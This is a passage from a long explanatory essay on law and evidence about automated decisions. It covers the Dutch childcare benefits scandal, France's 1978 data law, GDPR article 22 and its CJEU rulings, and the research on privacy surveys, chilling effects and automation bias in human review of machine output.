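The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints against federal agencies, examined the scheme early on. In April 2017 the Ombudsman criticised the scheme's confusing letters and recommended improvements, but did not find the scheme unlawful. The royal commission later concluded that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. Auditors normally depend on an agency for its documents, so they are better at finding mistakes the agency would like to correct than ones it wants to hide.

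### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Between about 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. It often demanded the whole benefit back over a small mistake. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid €200 of her own share might have to return all of it. Families lost their homes and savings, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

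From 2013 the authority used a risk model, trained on earlier applications, that scored new applications, and it sent those with the highest scores to an official. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that the official was not told why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection regulator had found in 2020 that the authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

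A person examined each selected application, so the model was not making automated decisions as the American auditors defined them, and their questionnaire might not have revealed it. An auditor who found the model could have tested it as Collier tested the St George's program, by changing an applicant's nationality and comparing the scores.

That test would not have uncovered the rule that turned a missing €200 into a debt of €10,000. The rule came from how officials and judges had interpreted the law. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that people must examine such systems in their organisational and political setting, because an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. He is right about the Dutch case, where a perfectly balanced model would still have sent parents into a ruinous procedure.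 At St George's the relationship was much clearer, since the score decided who got an interview.

A Dutch parliamentary inquiry concluded in February 2024 that ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed to protect people, and that such a failure could happen again. The government pays each recognised victim at least €30,000 and cancels many of their debts. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied, and officials had accepted more than 40,000 of them as victims.

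## Laws against decisions made only by computer

An official looked at every application that the Dutch risk model picked out, so formally a person decided each case. European law on automated decisions depends heavily on whether a person formally made the decision. The law goes back to France, where a plan to link the state's files became a scandal in 1974.

### The SAFARI affair

INSEE, the French statistics institute, kept a national register that gave each person an identifying number. Its SAFARI project was meant to computerize the register and have all public files use those numbers.

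A shared number makes files much easier to link. Suppose the tax office has a file on Jean Martin of Lyon, and the health insurance fund has files on 40 people with that name. To find the right one, a clerk must compare birth dates and addresses, and may pick the wrong man. If both offices file him under the same number, a computer can match his files immediately, and then everyone else's. Nobody has to move the files into one building, as was also true of the common codes that Edgar Dunn proposed in the United States.

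INSEE worked on the project in secret, which did nothing to calm people's fears, according to Vitalis in *Informatique et liberté*. In March 1974 *Le Monde* ran an article by Philippe Boucher headed "SAFARI ou la chasse aux Français" (SAFARI, or the hunt for the French). In response, the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, forbade government departments to link any more files without his permission and asked for a commission to propose safeguards. INSEE renamed the register and finished computerising it anyway.

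The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) consulted unions, employers, lawyers and computer firms, and found few actual abuses. Some private agencies sold employers information about workers they considered untrustworthy, but they did not yet keep it on computers. People could rarely see or dispute computer records about themselves, but this was also true of many paper files. Like Westin and Baker in the United States, the commission thought that old habits of secrecy and each department's focus on its own needs had held computers back.

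The commission did not expect this to last. The number of computers in French public administration had more than doubled between 1970 and 1974. Local health insurance offices held computer records on ten million people and planned to cover thirty million. The commission argued that France should act at once because most safeguards would take effect only gradually. Officials often told the commission that computers had aggravated or revealed a problem but had not created it. The commission thought this was generally true but too passive a response, because the much greater speed of computers turns a fairly theoretical problem into a practical one. It also wanted people to be able to dispute the "truths" that computers produced.

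### The law of January 1978

Jean Foyer, a member of parliament, championed the resulting bill, according to PATSTEC, a French programme for preserving scientific heritage. It became law on 6 January 1978. Article 2 set two limits on decisions that assess human behaviour:

- A court may not base such a decision on automated processing that defines a person's profile or personality.
- A public authority or private organisation may not use such processing as the *only* basis for such a decision.

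Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind any automated processing whose results were used against them.

Suppose a public housing office has a program that reads tenants' payment records and labels one tenant "unreliable". The office may consider the label when it decides whether to renew her lease, but it may not rely on the label alone. A judge in a dispute about the lease may not base the ruling even partly on the label. The tenant can ask which payments the program counted and how it concluded from them that she was unreliable. She can dispute the information if the program counted a payment that the bank had delayed, or the reasoning if it treated one late payment in ten years as proof of unreliability.

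The law did not cover every automated decision. For example, article 2 did not apply to a program that stopped a child benefit on the child's eighteenth birthday, even if the date of birth in the file was wrong, because the program did not define anyone's personality.

### The American rule on credit

In the 1970s Congress also addressed the use of computers to make decisions about people, but mostly by regulating lenders. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a lender who refused someone because of a credit bureau's report had to say so and name the bureau. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race and several other grounds, and gave rejected applicants a right to specific reasons.

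None of these provisions required a person to make the decision. Suppose a lender's program awards points for income, years in the same job and past repayments, and refuses anyone with fewer than 60. An applicant scores 52, and the program sends the refusal without anyone reading her form. This was legal, provided the scoring did not discriminate. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, the lender could not give the failing score as its reason and had to name the main factors behind it, such as a short time in her job. If the lender had her time in the job wrong, she would then know what to correct.

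Under the French law, the lender would have needed a ground besides the score. That gives the applicant a better chance if her circumstances don't fit the program's categories, but a lender can easily write down a second ground that nobody really considered. The American rule is easier to enforce because the applicant receives the reasons and can compare them with the facts. However, it doesn't require anyone to reconsider a decision if the facts are right but the scoring rule is foolish.

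### Why the two traditions differ

In *The right to a human in the loop* (2017), the American legal scholar Meg Leta Jones traces the difference between European and American law to two ideas of what automation does to people. European lawmakers thought that judging someone entirely by computer offended that person's dignity, so they gave people a right to have a human involved. American lawmakers tended to see full automation as a way to make decisions fairer and more objective.

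The American view is easier to understand given that loan officers had used their discretion to turn down married women and black applicants. A fixed list of points left them less room to do so. The French had reason to distrust state files in particular, because Vichy officials had created the national identifying number during the German occupation.

Jones's explanation accounts well for how each side justified its law, but it is harder to show that these attitudes caused the laws. The French scandal concerned the state and the American credit laws concerned private companies, so the two legislatures may have reached different answers partly because they started with different problems. When Congress dealt with federal files in the Privacy Act, it had much the same worries as the French. Opinion was also divided within each country. In Massachusetts, Weizenbaum made the argument about respect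 for persons, and the French commission wanted to control computing without paralysing it.

American and French law continue to differ on how judges may use automated assessments. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld a prison sentence from a judge who had consulted a computer-generated risk score, but ruled that such a score must not be the deciding factor. French law still forbids judges to base a decision on an automated assessment of someone's personality.

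### From the French article to European law

The French rule is one of the clearest cases in which an early concern about computers shaped present law. The European Commission's first draft of a data protection directive, published in 1990, would have protected people from an "administrative or private decision" that assessed their conduct based solely on automatic processing that defined their "profile or personality". Apart from the omission of courts, this is close to a translation of article 2. Drafters with similar worries would hardly have arrived at the same unusual phrases on their own, though they might have invented a similar rule.

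The final directive of 1995 stated the rule more generally in article 15. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since 2018, keeps the rule in article 22. The right to know the reasoning descends from article 3 in the same way.

| Law | Decisions covered | Limit on the computer's role | What people can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| French law, 1978 | Those that assess human behaviour | An automated profile may not be the only basis, or any basis in court | The information and the reasoning |
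| EU directive, 1995 | Those with legal or other significant effects | No decision based solely on processing that evaluates personal aspects, such as creditworthiness | The "logic involved" |
| GDPR, 2016 | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | No decision based solely on automated processing of any kind | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" |

The GDPR covers more than the French law did, because it applies even if the program doesn't assess anyone's personality. The French article probably wouldn't have covered a scheme like Robodebt, but article 22 of the GDPR would.

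The GDPR also has exceptions that the French law lacked. An organisation may let a computer decide alone if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person has the right to demand human intervention, to give their side and to contest the decision. A lender can therefore often automate its refusals legally if it reviews those that applicants challenge. These reviews help applicants who know their rights and have the time to use them.

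In 2018 France's Constitutional Council held that an authority may not base a decision about an individual entirely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control. The authority must be able to explain in detail how the algorithm works.

### The word "solely"

Suppose a bank's computer rejects 600 loan applications a day, and one employee has to click "confirm" on each. In an eight-hour day she has 48 seconds per case. She sees only the score and cannot approve a loan for anyone below the limit. If the law requires only that a person take part, the bank can avoid article 22 by paying one employee's salary.

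The European Commission warned of this danger in 1992, when it explained its revised draft of the directive. It said that a computer's output looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abandon his or her own responsibility. But the final text applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so on a literal reading it doesn't cover decisions made by a person who relies too heavily on the computer's output.

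European data protection authorities therefore rejected the literal reading in guidance they completed in 2018. For a review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The bank employee would meet none of these requirements. An applicant would find this harder to prove, because applicants see only a letter of refusal. The bank's records would show how often the employee overruled the computer, though a low figure could also mean that the computer was usually right.

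Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers after its software detected signs of fraud, and it said that employees had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the employees' involvement was little more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had, and it had not heard from the drivers before deactivating their accounts.

Some scholars think the rule addresses the wrong problem. In an earlier article, Jones argued that people are always involved somewhere, and that laws focused on automation fail to address how the person and the machine affect each other. Crootof and colleagues warn that policymakers often respond to worries about an algorithm by adding a person to the process, without asking whether a person can do that job. At the bank, for example, giving the employee ten minutes per case would better satisfy the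 law, but it would not help much if she still saw only the score.

Huq goes further and doubts that a general right to a human decision is justified. He considers accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for individual treatment, and side effects on others, and finds that none of them supports such a right in general. He would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. A credit score is well calibrated if, for example, about 10 per cent of the people it gives a 10 per cent risk of default do default.

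Huq's proposal would catch a program that is wrong about many people more reliably than a token reviewer would. It does less for one person whose record is wrong, since a score can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about her. Huq could answer that she needs a right to correct her record, which a computer could process. That would be enough if the error were a wrong date, but if she had missed payments because she was in hospital, a person would have to decide whether that ought to matter.

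### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores for banks and other businesses. A bank refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it declined to give the details. A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether article 22 applied to SCHUFA, and the CJEU ruled on the question in *OQ v Land Hessen* on 7 December 2023.

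Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision, not SCHUFA. The CJEU disagreed, since a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

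Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that there would otherwise be a gap in the law. SCHUFA could say that it only prepared the decision, and the bank could say that a person had made it. The bank would not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score anyway, so the applicant would have nobody to ask.

The judgment makes a token reviewer at the bank much less useful, because SCHUFA's computer has already made the decision that counts by the time the employee clicks "confirm". But the judges did not say how much human involvement stops a decision from being "solely" automated. If a bank calculates its own scores, the argument about a gap is weaker, because the bank has the formula and can explain it. Whether its employee's click counts still depends on what "solely" means.

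"Strongly" is also a matter of degree. A bank that refuses 99 of every 100 applicants with poor scores clearly draws strongly on the scores. It is less clear whether a bank does so if it refuses 60 and lends to the other 40 after looking at their payslips. SCHUFA's own legal duties depend on how heavily a bank relies on its scores, but SCHUFA may not know this.

The CJEU did not prohibit credit scoring. It sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German law provided a valid exemption.

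### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The second case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so she wanted to know why she had been refused. Dun & Bradstreet resisted giving details, partly because it considered its method a trade secret.

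According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court held on 27 February 2025 that the explanation of an automated decision must enable the person affected to understand and challenge it. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can see which of their data it used and how. A complicated formula is not enough, because most people could not use it to challenge the decision. The court suggested that a company could instead tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

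Such an explanation might be that CK would have passed if she had lived at her present address for three years instead of one. She could check this against her own life, and an auditor could test it by running the program again with the changed data. But the explanation can still mislead, because if two factors would each have changed the result, the company can mention the harmless one and leave out the embarrassing one.

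A company that cites a trade secret must still give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

Both judgments strengthen the right that began as article 3 of the French law, because an applicant can now demand reasons from the company that produced the score. But enforcement is slow. The Vienna court referred CK's case to the CJEU in February 2022 and waited three years for an answer, and few people would pursue a case for that long over a €10 phone contract.

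### The law in late 2026

The United Kingdom kept article 22 when it left the EU, but largely reversed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which generally lets organisations make significant decisions by computer alone. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. This brings Britain closer to the American approach of the 1970s, although the American credit laws did not require human review. The British text is clearer than the EU's about token reviewers, because it treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved.

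The European Commission proposed changes to article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. It wanted to rewrite the article as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and to relax the exception for contracts. Under a strict reading of the present text, a bank can't call automation "necessary" if its staff could decide the applications themselves. The proposal would allow automation to count as necessary even then.

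EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company could have people decide almost any application if it hired enough of them, so a strict reading leaves very little of the exception. But if convenience is enough, the exception could cover most consumer contracts, which would leave people with only the right to ask for a review afterwards.

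The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, took a middle position in their drafts. EDRi welcomed the first one in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because it appeared to drop the new structure. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April, describes a later draft that kept article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. That draft moved the easier test for contracts into a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret a law. Under the recital, a company would not have to show that only a computer could have made the decision. The draft discussed in June left this part unchanged.

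Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council agreed its position on the whole package on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. Until they agree, article 22 applies as it stands.

The EU's AI Act addresses the token reviewer more directly. For high-risk uses, which include most credit scoring of individuals, organisations must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Designers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume all is well when it gives no warning, despite other evidence. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI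 built into regulated products. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes the compromise behind the delay. Until December 2027, someone who suspects that a bank's reviewer only clicks "confirm" will have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

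## Surveys and experiments on surveillance and trust in machines

The EU requires a competent person to oversee high-risk systems, on the assumption that this person will notice when a system is wrong. In his case against the Army, Arlo Tatum argued that people become more careful about what they say when they know the government is watching. Psychologists have tested both ideas in experiments. Before those experiments, pollsters were already asking the public how it felt about computers.

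### Two views of the computer

In 1963 Robert Lee, a researcher at IBM, asked about 3,000 American adults whether they agreed with a series of statements about computers. He worked out which answers tended to go together and found two clusters, publishing the results in 1970. In the first, computers were useful tools for science, industry and the space programme. In the second, they were unsettling machines that could think as people do.

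The two views were largely independent, so Lee could not predict from someone's answers on usefulness whether that person also found computers unsettling. Placing the public on a single scale from enthusiasm to fear is therefore misleading.

In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS) and *Time* magazine surveyed 1,001 adults by telephone. A notice in the magazine *Computer*, *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), apparently describes this survey. About 38 per cent agreed that computers were a real threat to people's privacy, but 58 per cent expected that someone would use computers for surveillance in the future, so how worried respondents seemed depended on the question.

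Some survey questions called for knowledge that respondents did not have. Creative Computing (1976), a magazine for hobbyists, reported that 61 per cent of the adults in its own survey thought it possible to design computer systems that protect the privacy of data, while 26 per cent thought it impossible. Among young people the figures were 49 and 16 per cent. The magazine commented that not even a computer's designer knows for sure, and concluded that some people are optimists and some are pessimists. Ten years earlier, Paul Baran had been unwilling to promise Congress a foolproof system, so the 61 per cent figure measures confidence in engineers but does not show whether that confidence was deserved.

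Louis Harris's polling firm asked the same question about computers and privacy several times in the 1970s. Its best-known survey, for the insurance company Sentry with Alan Westin as adviser, surveyed about 1,500 adults in late 1978. The table shows some of these results alongside recent ones from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The questions are paraphrased.

| Year | Pollster | Question | Answer |
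|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | AFIPS and *Time* | Are computers a real threat to people's privacy? | 38% agreed |
| 1974 | Harris | Are present uses of computers an actual threat to personal privacy? | 38% yes |
| 1978 | Harris | The same question | 54% yes |
| 1978 | Harris | How concerned are you about threats to your personal privacy? | 64% very or somewhat |
| 2019 | Pew | How concerned are you about the government's collection of data about you? | 64% very or somewhat |
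| 2023 | Pew | The same question | 71% very or somewhat |
| 2025 | Pew | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 50% more concerned |

The two figures of 64 per cent do not prove that nothing changed in 41 years, because the surveys asked different questions. Harris asked about threats to privacy from any source, including burglars and nosy neighbours, while Pew asked about one thing the government does. Pew's respondents also answered online, and people may admit to less worry, or more, when they are talking to an interviewer. Only answers to the same question can be safely compared. Those answers show a rise of 16 points between 1974 and 1978, far more than chance would produce in samples of this size, and a smaller rise between 2019 and 2023.

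The rise in worry in the 1970s is hard to connect with any rise in harm. The public knew nothing about the National Security Agency's watch list while the agency was using it. Worry grew later, in the years when Congress exposed such abuses. People seem to have reacted to what they learned, and secret surveillance does not raise the worry that surveys measure until somebody reveals it.

Pew's question about AI, put to about 5,000 adults in June 2025, has the weakness that Lee's result exposed. Only 10 per cent said they were more excited than concerned, and 38 per cent said they were equally excited and concerned. The 38 per cent could include people who find AI both marvellous and frightening, and people who hardly think about it. The question is still useful for following a trend, because Pew has repeated it. In 2021, 37 per cent were more concerned than excited.

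People's concern also depends on who collects the data. Conrey and Haney (2024), in *Understanding Attitudes Toward Police Surveillance*, cite the 2019 Pew survey, in which 79 per cent were concerned about data collection by companies and 64 per cent about collection by the government. They also surveyed 131 students and 299 people recruited online. Those who used more consumer surveillance technology accepted police surveillance more readily, and so did those with authoritarian views on the law. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether having a camera on the front door gets people used to being filmed or whether people who already like cameras buy more of them.

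### Whether being watched changes what people say

When the Supreme Court ruled against Tatum in 1972, nobody had much evidence on whether surveillance discourages speech. In 1975, Gregory White and Philip Zimbardo, the psychologist known for the Stanford Prison Experiment, tried to provide some. They argued that if surveillance inhibits people, it has breached the First Amendment "at least" psychologically, and that courts might have to take this into account. Hacking With Care's *The "chilling effects" of surveillance on freedom of speech* (2014) reprints their summary.

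Two theories make opposite predictions about how people respond to being watched. One predicts that they will try to blend into the crowd and so avoid giving opinions. According to the other, called reactance, people who sense a threat to their freedom assert it, so they speak out and attack whoever is threatening them.

White and Zimbardo asked students for their views on marijuana. They told some of them that a videotape of the interview would go to the FBI. Independently of this, they actually taped some students and not others, which gave four groups:

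| | Taped | Not taped |
|---|---|---|
| **Told of the FBI** | Threat and camera | Threat alone |
| **Not told** | Camera alone | Neither |

With only the first and last groups, a difference between them could have come from the threat or from nervousness about being on camera. The other two groups let the experimenters separate these causes.

The threat mostly made people cautious. According to the journalist Glenn Greenwald's *No Place to Hide* (2014), 44 per cent of the students who expected to be monitored argued for legalising marijuana, compared with 77 per cent of the others. The threatened students also used words such as "you" and "they" more often, which distanced them somewhat from the opinions they gave. About 31 per cent of them sought the interviewer's approval, for instance by asking whether an answer was all right, compared with 7 per cent of the others. The second theory also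 received some support, since White and Zimbardo concluded that surveillance increased disrespect for the government.

Because students were randomly assigned to hear the threat, it probably caused the difference. The result is harder to apply to Tatum's situation. Marijuana was illegal, so a student on tape might have feared prosecution, whereas Tatum's card recorded a lawful speech. The students also heard about the FBI minutes before they spoke. People who vaguely suspect that a file exists may react much less, or they may stay careful for years, which an hour-long experiment could not detect.

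*Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) argues that lawyers are wrong to think people who are being watched keep quiet mainly because they fear punishment. Penney thinks they mainly conform. When they are unsure what is acceptable, they do what other people seem to do, which changes what they say as well as silencing them. White and Zimbardo's experiment fits either account. A 2016 experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff is better evidence for Penney's, because the opinion it asked about, on American air strikes on Islamic State, was lawful to express. Some participants first read terms of agreement reminding them that their online activity could be monitored. Among these, people who thought their view was unpopular became less willing to express it.

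The disclosures of June 2013 about the NSA's internet surveillance gave researchers something close to a natural experiment. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney counted visits to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after the news. Visits dropped immediately, by between 20 and 30 per cent according to press reports. The readers did not know they were being studied, so this study avoids the artificial setting of the 1975 experiment.

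The field study could not control for other events that year. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) cautiously says that the revelations "coincided with" the drop. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably sent many people to articles about terrorism, so some decline by June would have been natural. Page counts also do not show why a particular reader stayed away.

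A separate study of Google searches in 41 countries, by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, makes a pure coincidence less likely. It found that searches for terms people thought might get them into trouble with the government fell by roughly 4 per cent. Penney found a much larger effect in different data. Together, the two results make it likely that some people avoided sensitive subjects, though how many is very uncertain.

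### The simulated flights

The European Commission warned in 1992 that people give a computer's output too much weight. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA, set out to measure this. They distinguished errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

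Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes the main experiment. Eighty students each "flew" eight trials of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They had to do several things at once:

- keep a moving target centred with a joystick
- press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map
- watch four gauges and press the right button when one went into a red zone, or a reset button when three did so together

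Half the students also had an automated aid, which displayed a message when something needed attention and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right. The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, displayed no message for six and gave wrong advice on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, or 41 per cent, compared with 0.18, or 3 per cent, for those without it. (The report elsewhere gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65 per cent, which is inconsistent with this average.) When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

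These are the figures people usually quote, and they make the aid look like a bad idea. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) thought they should set off "alarm bells" about modern cockpits. The summary of the published article, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, also states that the people without automation did better. But the NASA report gives average scores for all 100 events, and the aided group came out ahead:

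| Events | Number | Correct with aid | Correct without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid was wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| **All** | **100** | **88.7** | **83.7** |

The 6.0 does not appear in the report but can be calculated by subtraction from the other scores. With the aid, users gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the events where it failed, a net gain of five.

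If all mistakes are equally serious, the aid helped, but if a mistake on one of the 12 faulty events is more than about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary mistake (11.2 ÷ 6.2), the students would have been better off without it. In an aircraft or a warning centre, mistakes may well be more serious in the rare events that the machine's designers didn't provide for.

The students guessed that the aid was right about 81 or 82 per cent of the time, when it was right about 94 per cent of the time by each of two measures, so they weren't following it out of a belief that it was nearly perfect. Those who made more errors tended to say that the aid had let them hand over responsibility for watching the gauges. The aid didn't make the work feel easier or improve their performance with the joystick.

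### Training, partners and accountability

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether adding a second person helps by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs who shared responsibility for monitoring. The pairs were just as likely to miss events and just as likely to follow bad advice. This may be because each partner relied on the other, much as the single students relied on the aid.

The experimenters also told some participants about automation bias and how to avoid it. This reduced errors of commission but not of omission. The difference makes sense, because a trained person can check a wrong message, but nothing prompts a check when the aid gives no warning. The person then has to keep watching all the time, which is the work the aid was supposed to take over. The EU's AI Act relies partly on making overseers aware of automation bias. This evidence suggests that awareness would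 help more against bad advice than against missing warnings.

Skitka's participants were students with ten minutes of practice, and missing a gauge put no one's life at risk. Mosier, Skitka and Heers therefore tested airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots also made both kinds of error. Some later remembered seeing other signs of a problem, though the simulator had never displayed them, which suggests that an investigator shouldn't rely on a reviewer's own account of having checked.

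Telling pilots that they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. In a later experiment by Skitka's group, students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for accuracy. These mixed results give little reason to expect that requiring a signature on a form will produce a real review.

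### Newer experiments with AI advice

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a much larger experiment in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system, whose described level of competence varied, and could change their answer.

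Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make some reviewers worse, by giving them confidence in the machine before they understand how it fails. However, Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone.

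Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, because a person who is bad at recognising aircraft should usually accept good advice. The participants were also members of the public who, unlike the crew of the *Vincennes*, had nothing at stake. An online survey can't reproduce that crew's fear, though it can reproduce the ambiguity of their situation.

In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. They scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for those who received correct advice, so the training evidently didn't fully protect them from bad advice. But every doctor had the model's advice, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better without it. The flawed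 advice was also wrong in half the cases, and few hospitals would keep a system with that error rate.

A reviewer's skill may also fade. Another 2025 study followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences between the patients could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, it is a problem for any plan that depends on people taking over when the machine fails.

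### When a reviewer helps

Suppose a program decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 60 of these errors but also overturns 5 per cent of the 900 correct decisions. That leaves 40 old errors and adds 45 new ones, so review reduces the total from 100 to 85. Now suppose a better program gets only 20 wrong. The same reviewer corrects 12 of them but wrongly overturns 49 of the 980 correct decisions, so review raises the total from 20 to 57.

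Reviewing every case therefore becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as programs improve, unless reviewers improve too. Experiments support this. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, probably because they knew when to ignore it, but adding a person tended to make results worse when the AI was better.

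The calculation changes if people ask for a review themselves, as European law allows in some cases. Someone who knows that her record is wrong is more likely to complain than someone whose refusal was justified. If 30 of every 100 complaints are well founded, the reviewer above will correct 18 errors and introduce about four new ones. Relying on complaints misses people who don't know why they were refused, because they won't complain.

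Some of the better evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, though nobody had told them about the fault. Staff could form their own view because they also had the caller's account and the family's records. The officers who recognised the false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980 also had information besides the alarms themselves.

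Skitka's students also had independent information, from gauges they knew to be accurate, but still followed the aid about two-thirds of the time when it was wrong. Access to other evidence is evidently not enough to prevent such errors. The students had several tasks competing for their attention and a few seconds for each event, while the welfare staff decided one case at a time, about a real child.

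Designers can also divide the work so that people do more than approve the machine's decisions. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, a program scored each X-ray for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, whereas in the standard procedure two read every image. Screening with the program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard procedure, and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent without many more false alarms. According to results published in January 2026, it led to no more cancers being found between screenings than the standard procedure did.

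Unlike the laboratory studies, this trial had real patients, trained staff and an outcome that matters. It is good evidence that this combination of people and program works better than two radiologists. Because no group of women had their X-rays read by the program alone, the trial does not show how much of the benefit came from the people.
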